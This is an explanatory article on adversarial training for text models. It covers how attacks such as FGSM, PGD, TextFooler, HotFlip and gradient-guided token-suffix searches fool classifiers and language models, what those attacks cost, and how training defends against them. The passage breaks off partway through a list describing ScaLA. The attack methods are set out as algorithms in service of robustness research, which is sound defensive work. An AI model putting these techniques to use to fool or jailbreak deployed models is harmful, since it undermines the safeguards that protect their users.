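# Adversarial training for text models and the Frank–Wolfe view of its efficiency

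## What adversarial training is and why it costs so much

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust, meaning hard to fool with deliberately altered inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each example to make the model fail, and the model then learns to answer correctly on the altered version. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers from about 2014 and later applied it to text classifiers and chat models. Its main drawback is that computing these alterations, called attacks, usually takes several times as much work as the learning itself. Text adds another difficulty, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. The Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm, is one way to compute the attacks, and it also provides a measure of when more computation would barely improve an attack.

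### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives one for a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The original sentence was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack program, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The altered sentence still reads as a complaint, but the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive.

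Such cases were easy to find. On sentences of this kind, the same program cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model then among the best text classifiers, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When people labelled a sample of reviews altered to fool a smaller network, their labels for the altered and original versions matched 92% of the time.

Image models have the same weakness, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image consists of thousands of numbers. If an attacker shifts each one by an amount ε too small to see, and chooses every shift so that it pushes the output the same way, the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes noticeably.

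### The min–max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the change the attack makes to the input. S is the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The maximization inside the brackets is the attack, and the computation that searches for the maximum is the inner loop. The minimization outside is the training. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, no perturbation in S would fool the model, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

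Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so every practical method approximates it, usually with the gradient. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. A forward pass runs the input through the model to compute the output and loss, and a backward pass then computes the gradient from the loss. For text, the input numbers make up embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words).

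The allowed set is usually defined by a bound on the perturbation's size. A per-coordinate bound lets each number change by at most ε, so the allowed perturbations fill a box. A Euclidean bound limits the straight-line length of the whole perturbation to ε, so they fill a ball. The corners of a box with d coordinates are farthest from its centre, at a Euclidean distance of ε√d. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 3,072 numbers per picture. The usual per-coordinate bound is 8/255 of the brightness range, so the corners are about 1.74 times that range from the centre.

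### One step or several: FGSM and PGD

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient once, at the unaltered input, and moves every coordinate by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

If the loss were linear in the input, the FGSM attack would be the strongest one allowed by the per-coordinate bound. The linear oracle in the Frank–Wolfe method returns the same attack under that bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM attacks, and its error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

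A real network's loss bends, and a gradient taken at x may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes shorter steps and looks again after each:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Move a distance α along the gradient's sign, for a per-coordinate bound, or along the gradient itself, scaled to length one, for a Euclidean bound.
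4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, go back to the nearest point inside. For a box this means cutting each coordinate off at −ε or ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 until T steps are done.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a bound of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. To check whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in many different places but at very similar losses. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks will rarely do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated point with higher loss. In their experiments, networks trained only on FGSM with a large bound had no robustness to PGD.

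### Counting the passes

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measure computation in backward passes, which take most of the time. Let N be the number of training examples, E the number of epochs (complete runs through the training data) and T the number of attack steps. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per example per epoch, or N·E in total. Adversarial training needs T more each time to build the attack, which brings the total to N·E·(T+1).

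With T = 10 attack steps, training takes 11·N·E backward passes, eleven times the ordinary number. With T = 1 it takes 2·N·E. The IMDB collection of film reviews has 25,000 training texts, so an epoch takes 25,000 backward passes in ordinary training, 50,000 with one attack step and 275,000 with ten. Yang and colleagues needed about two hours for one epoch of PGD training on IMDB, using BERT-base and a single graphics card.

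The count somewhat overstates the ratio because some backward passes take more computation than others. A backward pass that updates the model must also compute gradients for all the weights, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The backward pass in an attack step doesn't need those gradients and takes about as much as one. On this basis, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step training iteration is equivalent to 27 forward passes: 20 for the attack, one for the clean image and six for an update that compares clean and attacked versions. An ordinary iteration is equivalent to three, so the ratio is nine. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports training times on CIFAR-10 of 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 minutes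 for ordinary training. The ratio is 6.9, compared with eight by the simple count.

Attack steps still account for much of the computation in adversarial training of newer language models. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) count about four arithmetic operations per weight and token for an attack step, and six for an ordinary training pass. In latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations partway through its layers, eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation. Perturbing the input embeddings requires a backward pass through the whole model, and the attack's share is then 80% by their formula. The method in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) still needs one forward and one backward pass for every step of the inner loop. Its saving comes from finding K perturbations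 in the same run, which takes roughly K times the activation memory.

Adversarial training can be made faster. Shafahi and colleagues used the backward pass of each weight update to update the perturbation too, and trained on each batch several times in a row. Training took 785 minutes and gave about the same robustness as seven-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) returned to FGSM, added a random starting point, and reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, partly thanks to general techniques for fast training. It also named a risk of one-step training, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. The number of steps can therefore affect robustness as well as training time.

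### Why text is harder

PGD depends on making small changes to the input. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but words are discrete. A step along the gradient from the embedding of "contrived" will almost always end at a point that doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

Attacks on text must also preserve meaning, because replacing a single word can change the correct label. With images, the bound ε serves as an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the label stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small study with human viewers that roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fitted their labels. For text, Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that must judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, although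 "girl" is a near neighbour of "kid". A model trained on that substitution with the old label would learn a mistake. Attack programs for text therefore use filters for synonyms, parts of speech and sentence similarity, which take time to run and still let some errors through.

The search is also large. If a text has n words and each has m possible substitutes, there are (m+1)ⁿ − 1 altered texts to consider, as Yoo and Qi (2021) explain in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has nearly four quadrillion. Search programs therefore use shortcuts, such as ranking the words by importance and replacing them one at a time, but Yoo and Qi note that a single adversarial example can still take up to tens of thousands of forward passes. TextFooler needed fewer, an average of 1,134 per IMDB review against BERT. Ten steps of PGD take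 only ten forward and ten backward passes.

### Continuous and discrete attacks

Researchers have responded with two kinds of attack. Continuous attacks move the embeddings freely within a bound and feed the moved vectors to the model, so the result need not correspond to real text. Discrete attacks substitute, insert or append words or tokens, which keeps the input as real text but requires a search over possible changes.

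*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines two sets of allowed attacks. For a discrete attack that appends a suffix, the set contains every sequence of a fixed number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, it has about 10⁹⁰ members. For the continuous attack, each token's embedding E(v) becomes E(v) + δ, where each δ has length at most ε. This set is a region of continuous space, so PGD works on it as it does on an image.

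Unlike training on substitutions, the continuous attack also needs no list of synonyms. Yang and colleagues point to experiments in which the robustness gained from substitution training dropped sharply when the attacker's list differed from the defender's. But a model trained on moved embeddings is never trained on an attacked text, so its robustness may not carry over to real word substitutions. They also cite earlier studies in which embedding-space training did little against such substitutions.

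He and colleagues compared both kinds of training on language models they had turned into film-review classifiers. Training against token suffixes took four to twenty times as much computation per step as training against perturbed embeddings. They then tested the models with a strong gradient-guided suffix search. On the largest model, with eight billion weights, this attack succeeded in 58% of attempts after token-based training and in 8% after embedding-based training. On the two smaller models, it succeeded equally often after either kind of training, in 35% of attempts on one model and 19% on the other. The token-based method might have done better with more rounds of training, which would have taken still more computation, so the comparison is better evidence of how much computation each method needs than of which kind of attack is more useful for training.

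### Measuring robustness

Two measures are common in this field. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, so lower is better for the defender. If the attacker tries only examples that the model originally classified correctly, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. BERT's fall from 86.0% to 11.5% corresponds to a success rate of about 87%. Neither number means much unless the reader knows the attack and its limits. For example, Yoo and Qi explain that their success rates look low because they allowed only substitutions that met strict conditions.

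Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a copy of the defended model that has been modified to have a known adversarial example. If the attack doesn't find that example, its failure against the original model is only weak evidence of robustness.

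A defence can also defeat standard attacks by accident. Some defences make the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, so PGD fails even though the examples all still exist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also recommends running several attacks and counting an example as safe only if all of them fail on it. The AutoAttack suite, now a common benchmark for images, combines four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack in 2024, after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training.

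Adversarial training needs such tests more than most defences do, because a model can adapt to the specific attack used in training. Researchers working on text were slow to adopt them. When Yoo and Qi reviewed this work in 2021, most studies had shown only that training on an attack helps against that same attack, a result they called "hardly surprising".

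## Training text classifiers on word substitutions

The most direct way to apply adversarial training to text is to train on sentences in which a program has replaced words with synonyms. Since 2017, researchers have reduced the computation needed to find such sentences, mainly by using the gradient to decide which words to replace and which synonyms to use.

### How a substitution attack works

Most attack programs do four things:

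1. **Choose candidates.** The program lists possible replacements for each word. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and takes the nearest neighbours. An attack called PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and one called PSO uses HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning.
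2. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
3. **Replace words.** Starting with the most important word, the program tries the candidates and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It then moves to the next word, until the label flips or the words run out.
4. **Check the meaning.** Filters reject a candidate if it is a different part of speech, or if a sentence encoder, a second model that measures similarity of meaning, finds the new text too far from the original.

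Ranking the words in a 200-word review takes about 200 forward passes. Trying 20 candidates for each of 20 words adds 400 more, plus the sentence encoder's computation.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on the altered text. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, e_a the embedding of the present word and e_b that of a candidate. Then:

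estimated rise in loss = g · (e_b − e_a)

For a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose g is (0.5, −1.0) and the current word is at (0.2, 0.3). A candidate at (0.6, 0.1) differs from it by (0.4, −0.2), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For a candidate at (0.1, 0.9), the estimate is −0.65, so that swap should lower the loss.

One forward and one backward pass give g for every position in the text. A 200-word text with 20 candidates per word has 4,000 possible single swaps, and testing them all would take 4,000 forward passes. The estimate takes only two passes and 4,000 dot products. It is exact only if the loss changes linearly between the two words' embeddings, which may be far apart. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps several promising partial attacks.

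The original experiments swapped characters in news articles from the four-topic AG News collection. To save computation during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran one backward pass and made all the best swaps at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. They then tested the models with the slower, stronger search. Training on perturbed embeddings lowered the search's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%. Training on HotFlip's swaps also reduced errors on unaltered articles, from 8.3% to 7.7%, and lowered the search's success rate to 69.3%, though the model was still easy to fool.

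Attacking a classifier by replacing whole words was harder. When replacements had to pass strict filters for similar meaning and part of speech, changing one or two words fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. How vulnerable a model appears depends heavily on which substitutions the tester allows.

### A2T: a cheaper search for training

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make word substitution practical during training. It changes two parts of TextFooler that use a lot of compute or memory. A2T ranks words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings instead of deleting them one at a time, so the ranking takes one forward and one backward pass. It also replaces the sentence encoder, which can occupy nine gigabytes of graphics memory, with a model that needs about a tenth as much.

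TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews against BERT. Changing only the ranking method cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988. A2T is therefore about three times as fast as TextFooler, a much smaller speedup than one might expect from HotFlip's arithmetic, because it uses the gradient only for ranking. It still runs the model on each candidate replacement, up to 200 times per text in training and 2,000 in testing.

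Training starts with one ordinary epoch, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program attacks training texts in random order until it has enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together, weighting their losses equally. Raising the share above 20% did not make the model more robust.

Attacks succeed less often as training makes the model more robust. Training used 20,000 IMDB reviews, so the target was 4,000 adversarial examples per epoch. Attacks on the ordinary model succeed 42.9% of the time, so reaching the target takes attacks on about 9,300 reviews. The success rate falls to 12.7% against the trained model, where attacking all 20,000 reviews would produce only about 2,500 examples. Both rates come from tests with the larger search limit, so training probably needed even more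 attempts.

The table shows BERT's results on film reviews (IMDB and the shorter Rotten Tomatoes texts), business reviews (Yelp) and sentence pairs (SNLI), where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Each cell gives the percentage for ordinary training, then for A2T training.

| Test set | Accuracy on unaltered text | A2T attack success | TextFooler success | PWWS success | PSO success |
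|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0 → 94.5 | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 87.5 → 70.9 | 43.8 → 16.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4 → 85.6 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 81.6 → 73.2 |
| Yelp | 96.3 → 96.7 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 40.3 → 26.4 |
| SNLI | 90.3 → 90.2 | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 98.5 → 97.5 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

A2T training barely lowered accuracy and greatly reduced the success of the attack used in training. Against TextFooler and PWWS, it helped noticeably only on IMDB. To measure robustness, researchers must attack the trained model afresh. The A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of 1,000 IMDB texts on which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, but a new TextFooler attack on the trained model still succeeded in 66% of attempts.

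The source of the substitute words also affected accuracy. In a variant of A2T, a language model proposed words that fitted the context. Training on these lowered accuracy on every test set, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suggest that a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning, making the original label wrong.

### The fast gradient projection method

The attack in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient to choose the replacement as well. It applies HotFlip's estimate to every synonym of every word, makes the swap with the highest score, and repeats until the label flips. A synonym here is any word whose counter-fitted embedding is within a distance of 0.5 of the original word's, and a successful attack must change fewer than a quarter of the words. The "projection" in the name is how far a swap moves the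 embedding along the gradient's direction; the method is not projected gradient descent.

Each round of the gradient-based attack takes one backward pass. In a test on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, the attack took 29 seconds on 200 AG News articles. A greedy search that tests every synonym took 643 seconds, and a genetic search, which keeps and recombines a population of altered texts, took 47,142 seconds, or about 13 hours. The model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 31.0% under the gradient-based attack, 35.0% under the greedy search and 26.5% under the genetic search.

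This let Wang and colleagues attack every training example using the model's current weights. They trained equally on original and altered texts and penalized differences between the model's raw scores for the two versions. The LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack rose to 88.0%, while its accuracy on the full unaltered test set fell only from 92.6% to 92.0%. On Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics, accuracy under the same attack rose from 5.5% to 67.5%.

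The penalty accounted for part of this gain. Without it, the LSTM reached 83.0% on AG News, and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of neighbouring words, reached 75.0% instead of 88.0%. These tests used only 200 texts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

### The synonym hull

A search over real words must either change one word at a time or estimate the combined effect of several changes. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduces adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), which lets the attack move all the embeddings at once, but keeps each one within the region defined by that word's synonyms.

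The region is the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If a word has T allowed replacements, counting the word itself, with embeddings v₁ to v_T, every point in the hull has the form:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Tv_T, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The convex hull of a word and its synonyms contains every weighted average of their embeddings. Putting all the weight on one synonym gives that synonym's embedding, and spreading the weight gives a point between words. Other methods had used a ball around the original word or a box around all its synonyms. Because synonyms lie at different distances and in different directions, a small ball misses some of them, while a large ball or a box includes many unrelated points. For a word with a single synonym, the hull is just the line between the two, which is a diagonal of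 the box. With embeddings of 300 numbers, such a box can have 2³⁰⁰ corners. Training against these extra points makes the model resist attacks that no substitution could produce, which can lower its accuracy.

Most points in the hull are still not words. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss that the attack tries to raise, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

H(w) = −(w₁ log w₁ + … + w_T log w_T)

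Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal, so the penalty pushes each position towards a real word. If the loss were linear, the penalty would be unnecessary, because a linear function always reaches its maximum over a hull at a corner. The Frank–Wolfe method also relies on this fact.

The attack adjusts T unrestricted numbers per word, and an exponential formula turns them into valid weights, so it never has to return to the allowed set as PGD does. It takes ten steps, so training still needs eleven times as many backward passes as ordinary training. With the small networks of the time, training took about two hours for an LSTM on IMDB with one graphics card, and 12 to 15 hours on the much larger SNLI.

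The results below are percentages for the LSTM on IMDB. Dong and colleagues gave every attack the same synonym list as the hull.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| HotFlip estimate, on words | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Hull with penalty (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

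The hull did best, though HotFlip's much simpler estimate came closer to it than the ball or the box did. The entropy penalty mattered most under PWWS, where removing it cut a CNN's accuracy from 75.7% to 61.6%. Under the genetic attack, removing it cut accuracy by only three points. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%, a large loss for a classifier used mostly on ordinary text.

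Much of the robustness came from the word vectors, which ASCC trains along with the rest of the model. Dong and colleagues copied these vectors into a new LSTM, froze them and trained the other weights normally. This model reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one with standard vectors. In principle, a developer could run the adversarial training once and reuse the vectors in several models.

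### Word frequency in place of the gradient

An attack can choose among synonyms using a rule that doesn't depend on the gradient. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six substitution attacks on three kinds of model and counted how often the words in the altered texts occurred in the training data. The average frequency of single words fell in 91% of successful attacks, as when "challenging" replaced "hard", and the average frequency of pairs of neighbouring words fell in 94%. Ordinary models were also less accurate when random substitutions lowered word frequency than when they raised it.

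They then trained models in the synonym hull with two rules. The gradient rule moved the synonym weights along the gradient of the loss, as usual. The word-pair rule used a table of counts to move them towards synonyms that formed rare word pairs. Averaged over three attacks and three models, robust accuracy on IMDB was 10.7% after ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient rule and 69.3% with the word-pair rule. On AG News the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. The CNN also lost less accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews with the word-pair rule, scoring 87.6% compared with 83.8% with the gradient rule.

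If such a crude rule works as well as the gradient, finding the highest possible loss may matter less than showing the model unfamiliar synonyms that keep the label. But the choice of synonyms still matters. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB was 46 points lower after training on random combinations of synonyms than after training with ASCC. Choosing rare words seems to find the hard cases with little computation.

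The experiment did not show a saving in time, because the training program still ran a forward and a backward pass on the intermediate text at every attack step to collect gradients for the weight update. Looking up the frequencies first and training only on the final text would avoid nearly all of these passes. Lu and colleagues came close to this when they added texts already rewritten with rarer words to the training set. They again found that word pairs were the best guide for choosing substitutions, but they compared this approach with random substitutions, not with gradient-guided training.

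### When the attacker uses other synonyms

A defender must choose a list of synonyms before training, but an attacker can use a different one. Most defences with formal guarantees assume that the defender knows the attacker's list, which Bouri and Saoud (2025) call unrealistic in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. FAT, the method of Yang and colleagues, avoids the problem by perturbing embeddings instead of using a synonym list.

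The A2T results support the objection only in part. PSO draws its synonyms from HowNet, which A2T never used in training, yet PSO's success rate on IMDB fell by 62%, almost as much as the rate for A2T's own attack. TextFooler uses the same kind of embeddings as A2T, but its success rate fell by only 22%. A2T may change at most 10% of the words and applies strict filters, so the looser limits of other attacks probably reduce the gains as much as their different synonyms do.

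In Bouri and Saoud's tests, ASCC remained effective against attacks that used different synonym sources. A BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) trained with ASCC kept 74.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS with WordNet, 76.8% under a genetic attack with counter-fitted embeddings and 75.5% under PSO with HowNet. But the experiments set a common limit of eight neighbours per word. If this limit applied to the attacks, their candidate substitutions differed less than the different sources suggest.

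ASCC did far worse on BERT. Under TextFooler at its default settings, accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 10.3% for an undefended model and the 70.2% that Dong and colleagues had measured under the genetic attack. The two tests differed in more than their substitution lists. The ASCC model tested with TextFooler was 87.8% accurate on unaltered reviews, ten points more than the earlier one, so its lower robustness may be a tradeoff for higher accuracy. Even so, robustness to one synonym attack is poor evidence of robustness to another.

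### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent scores against word substitution come from methods that build no attacks during training. Bouri and Saoud compute a ceiling M_ij on how fast each output i of a network layer can change with each input number j. If a substitution moves the inputs by δ, output i changes by at most the sum over j of M_ij·|δ_j|. Training lowers all these ceilings by adding them to the loss, which requires no inner loop. Training a BiLSTM this way took 25 seconds per epoch on IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for a method that passes boxes of possible inputs through the network. With BERT embeddings, accuracy was 92.1% on unaltered reviews and 90.6% under the TextFooler attack.

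*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty on curvature, which is how fast the sensitivity changes. On Yahoo! Answers, a CNN scored 88.6% under PWWS, compared with 66.2% for the 2025 method, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 72.8% to 63.3%. The score under attack exceeds the accuracy on unaltered text because it counts only texts the model classified correctly before the attack. Over all texts, robust accuracy is about 63.3% × 88.6%, or 56%.

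Whether this is an improvement depends on how the older score was calculated. If the 66.2% also covers only texts classified correctly beforehand, the 2025 method's robust accuracy over all texts is 48%, and it is better than the older method. But the 2025 paper gives the same number and describes its sample only as 1,000 random test texts. If the number covers all of them, the older method scores ten points higher.

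Both papers also report some accuracies under particular attacks as certified robust accuracy, which means accuracy that a proof guarantees. A stronger attack could lower these scores. The curvature term doesn't tighten the guarantee for a given network, because the 2025 bound already limits the change in output and the new formula adds a positive amount to that bound. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training. The 2026 experiments covered only CNNs and BiLSTMs, and both methods' bounds apply only to word substitutions, not to deletions or insertions.

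## Training text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings

Perturbing the embeddings requires no synonym list or search over words. However, most of the researchers who developed this approach wanted higher accuracy on ordinary text, and they tested the classifiers' resistance to actual word substitutions later or not at all.

### From words to embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought adversarial training to text by attacking the embeddings instead of the words. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and added the perturbation

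r = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss at s, and ‖g‖ is its Euclidean length. The perturbation is a single attack step under a Euclidean bound. For example, if g is (3, −4) and ε is 0.5, then ‖g‖ is 5 and the perturbation is (0.3, −0.4). FGSM would move both coordinates by 0.5, but this step moves the second coordinate further than the first because its slope is steeper.

A model could defeat this attack without becoming any more robust. It learns its embeddings during training, so it could make them so long that a perturbation of length ε would hardly matter. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues first normalise the embeddings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both weighted by how often each word occurs in the training texts.

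They also tried virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, then trains the model to keep them the same. The model can therefore learn from unlabelled texts, of which IMDB has 50,000. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) report in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that approximating the gradient of the virtual adversarial loss takes no more than two forward and two backward passes.

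On unperturbed IMDB reviews, an LSTM's error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with adversarial training and to 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. Random perturbations helped less than either. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

Miyato and colleagues proposed the method "exclusively" as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They limited it to this purpose because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. They ran no attacks on real text.

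### FreeLB: training on every attack step

Several attack steps usually find a stronger perturbation than one. In PGD training, however, the model learns only from the final perturbation, and the earlier passes serve only to find it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use every pass for both purposes. They apply the method during fine-tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model such as BERT learns a particular task. For each batch of texts, FreeLB does the following:

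1. Start from a small random perturbation of the embeddings.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the perturbation and the gradient for the model's weights.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α along its own gradient, scaled to length one, and bring it back inside the bound if necessary.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K passes are done, then update the weights once, using the total.

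Each update therefore averages over K versions of every text, as if the batch were K times larger, which is why the name stands for "free large-batch". The first version has only random noise added, and the last has had K − 1 attack steps, because the algorithm never trains on the perturbation it computes in the final round.

FreeLB takes K backward passes per example, one fewer than K-step PGD training. With three steps and 25,000 training texts, that is 75,000 backward passes per epoch instead of 100,000. The relative difference shrinks as K grows.

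Even this saving depends on how one counts computation. Zhu and colleagues treat the weight gradients as adding almost no computation, but computing them roughly doubles the work of a backward pass. If a PGD program skips them during the attack steps, its training takes the equivalent of 2K + 3 forward passes per example, while FreeLB takes 3K. The two are equal at K = 3, and FreeLB takes more computation for larger K. Its main advantage is that each weight update uses more versions of the text.

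The free method of Shafahi and colleagues updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation targets slightly older weights. FreeLB keeps the weights fixed until the attack is finished. It also keeps the same dropout mask, the random choice of which parts of the network to switch off, so that every attack step targets the same network. On RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs, reusing the mask raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%.

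The main test was GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same type, from 88.5 to 88.8. On the development data, FreeLB also did better than PGD and the free method. RoBERTa's median accuracy on RTE rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, but RTE scores varied by more than a point between runs with different random seeds.

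Zhu and colleagues measured robustness to perturbed embeddings by running 2,000 steps of PGD on the embeddings and recording how far the loss rose. On RTE the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. They didn't test attacks that substitute words.

FreeLB is still in use. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses three-step FreeLB as a baseline. However, the compute it requires can rule it out for larger models. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a language-understanding competition. On a smaller model, the team combined FreeLB with other training methods and got the same score as with a consistency penalty that takes less compute. The team dropped FreeLB for its larger model because of the extra passes.

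### Perturbations that depend on the token

FreeLB starts the perturbation from random noise and sets one bound on its size for the whole text. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, changed both. Their method stores the latest perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time the token appears. It also scales each token's perturbation by the ratio of that perturbation's length to the length of the longest one in the text, so tokens with little effect on the loss move less.

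With TAVAT, BERT-base scored 80.9 on GLUE, 0.4 points higher than with FreeLB. The paper gives the ordinary model's score as 78.3 in one place and 79.3 in another, so the gain over ordinary training is either 2.6 or 1.6 points. On RTE, accuracy was 74.0% with both stored perturbations and token-level scaling, 73.0% with only the scaling, 72.5% with only the stored perturbations, and 70.0% with neither.

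Li and Qiu added the stored perturbations to BERT's original embeddings and fine-tuned the model normally, with no inner loop. This raised accuracy on RTE from 63.5% with standard embeddings to 72.0%. Perturbations learned on a different task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, still raised it to 70.0%.

TAVAT did much less for robustness. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%.

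### Making adversarial fine-tuning faster

A strong attack may be unnecessary if the aim is accuracy on ordinary text. In *ScaLA*, Zhang, Naresh and He (2022) varied the number of attack steps while fine-tuning BERT on a question-answering task. Training time rose almost in proportion to the number of steps, but accuracy was highest with one step.

ScaLA combines four changes:

- **One attack step.** A single gradient step replaces the longer inner loop.
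- **A delayed start.** Training begins normally and adds perturbations only in later epochs, when the weights are closer to their final values.
- **Large batches.** Each update uses about a thousand texts instead of 32, so 32 graphics cards spend less time exchanging results.
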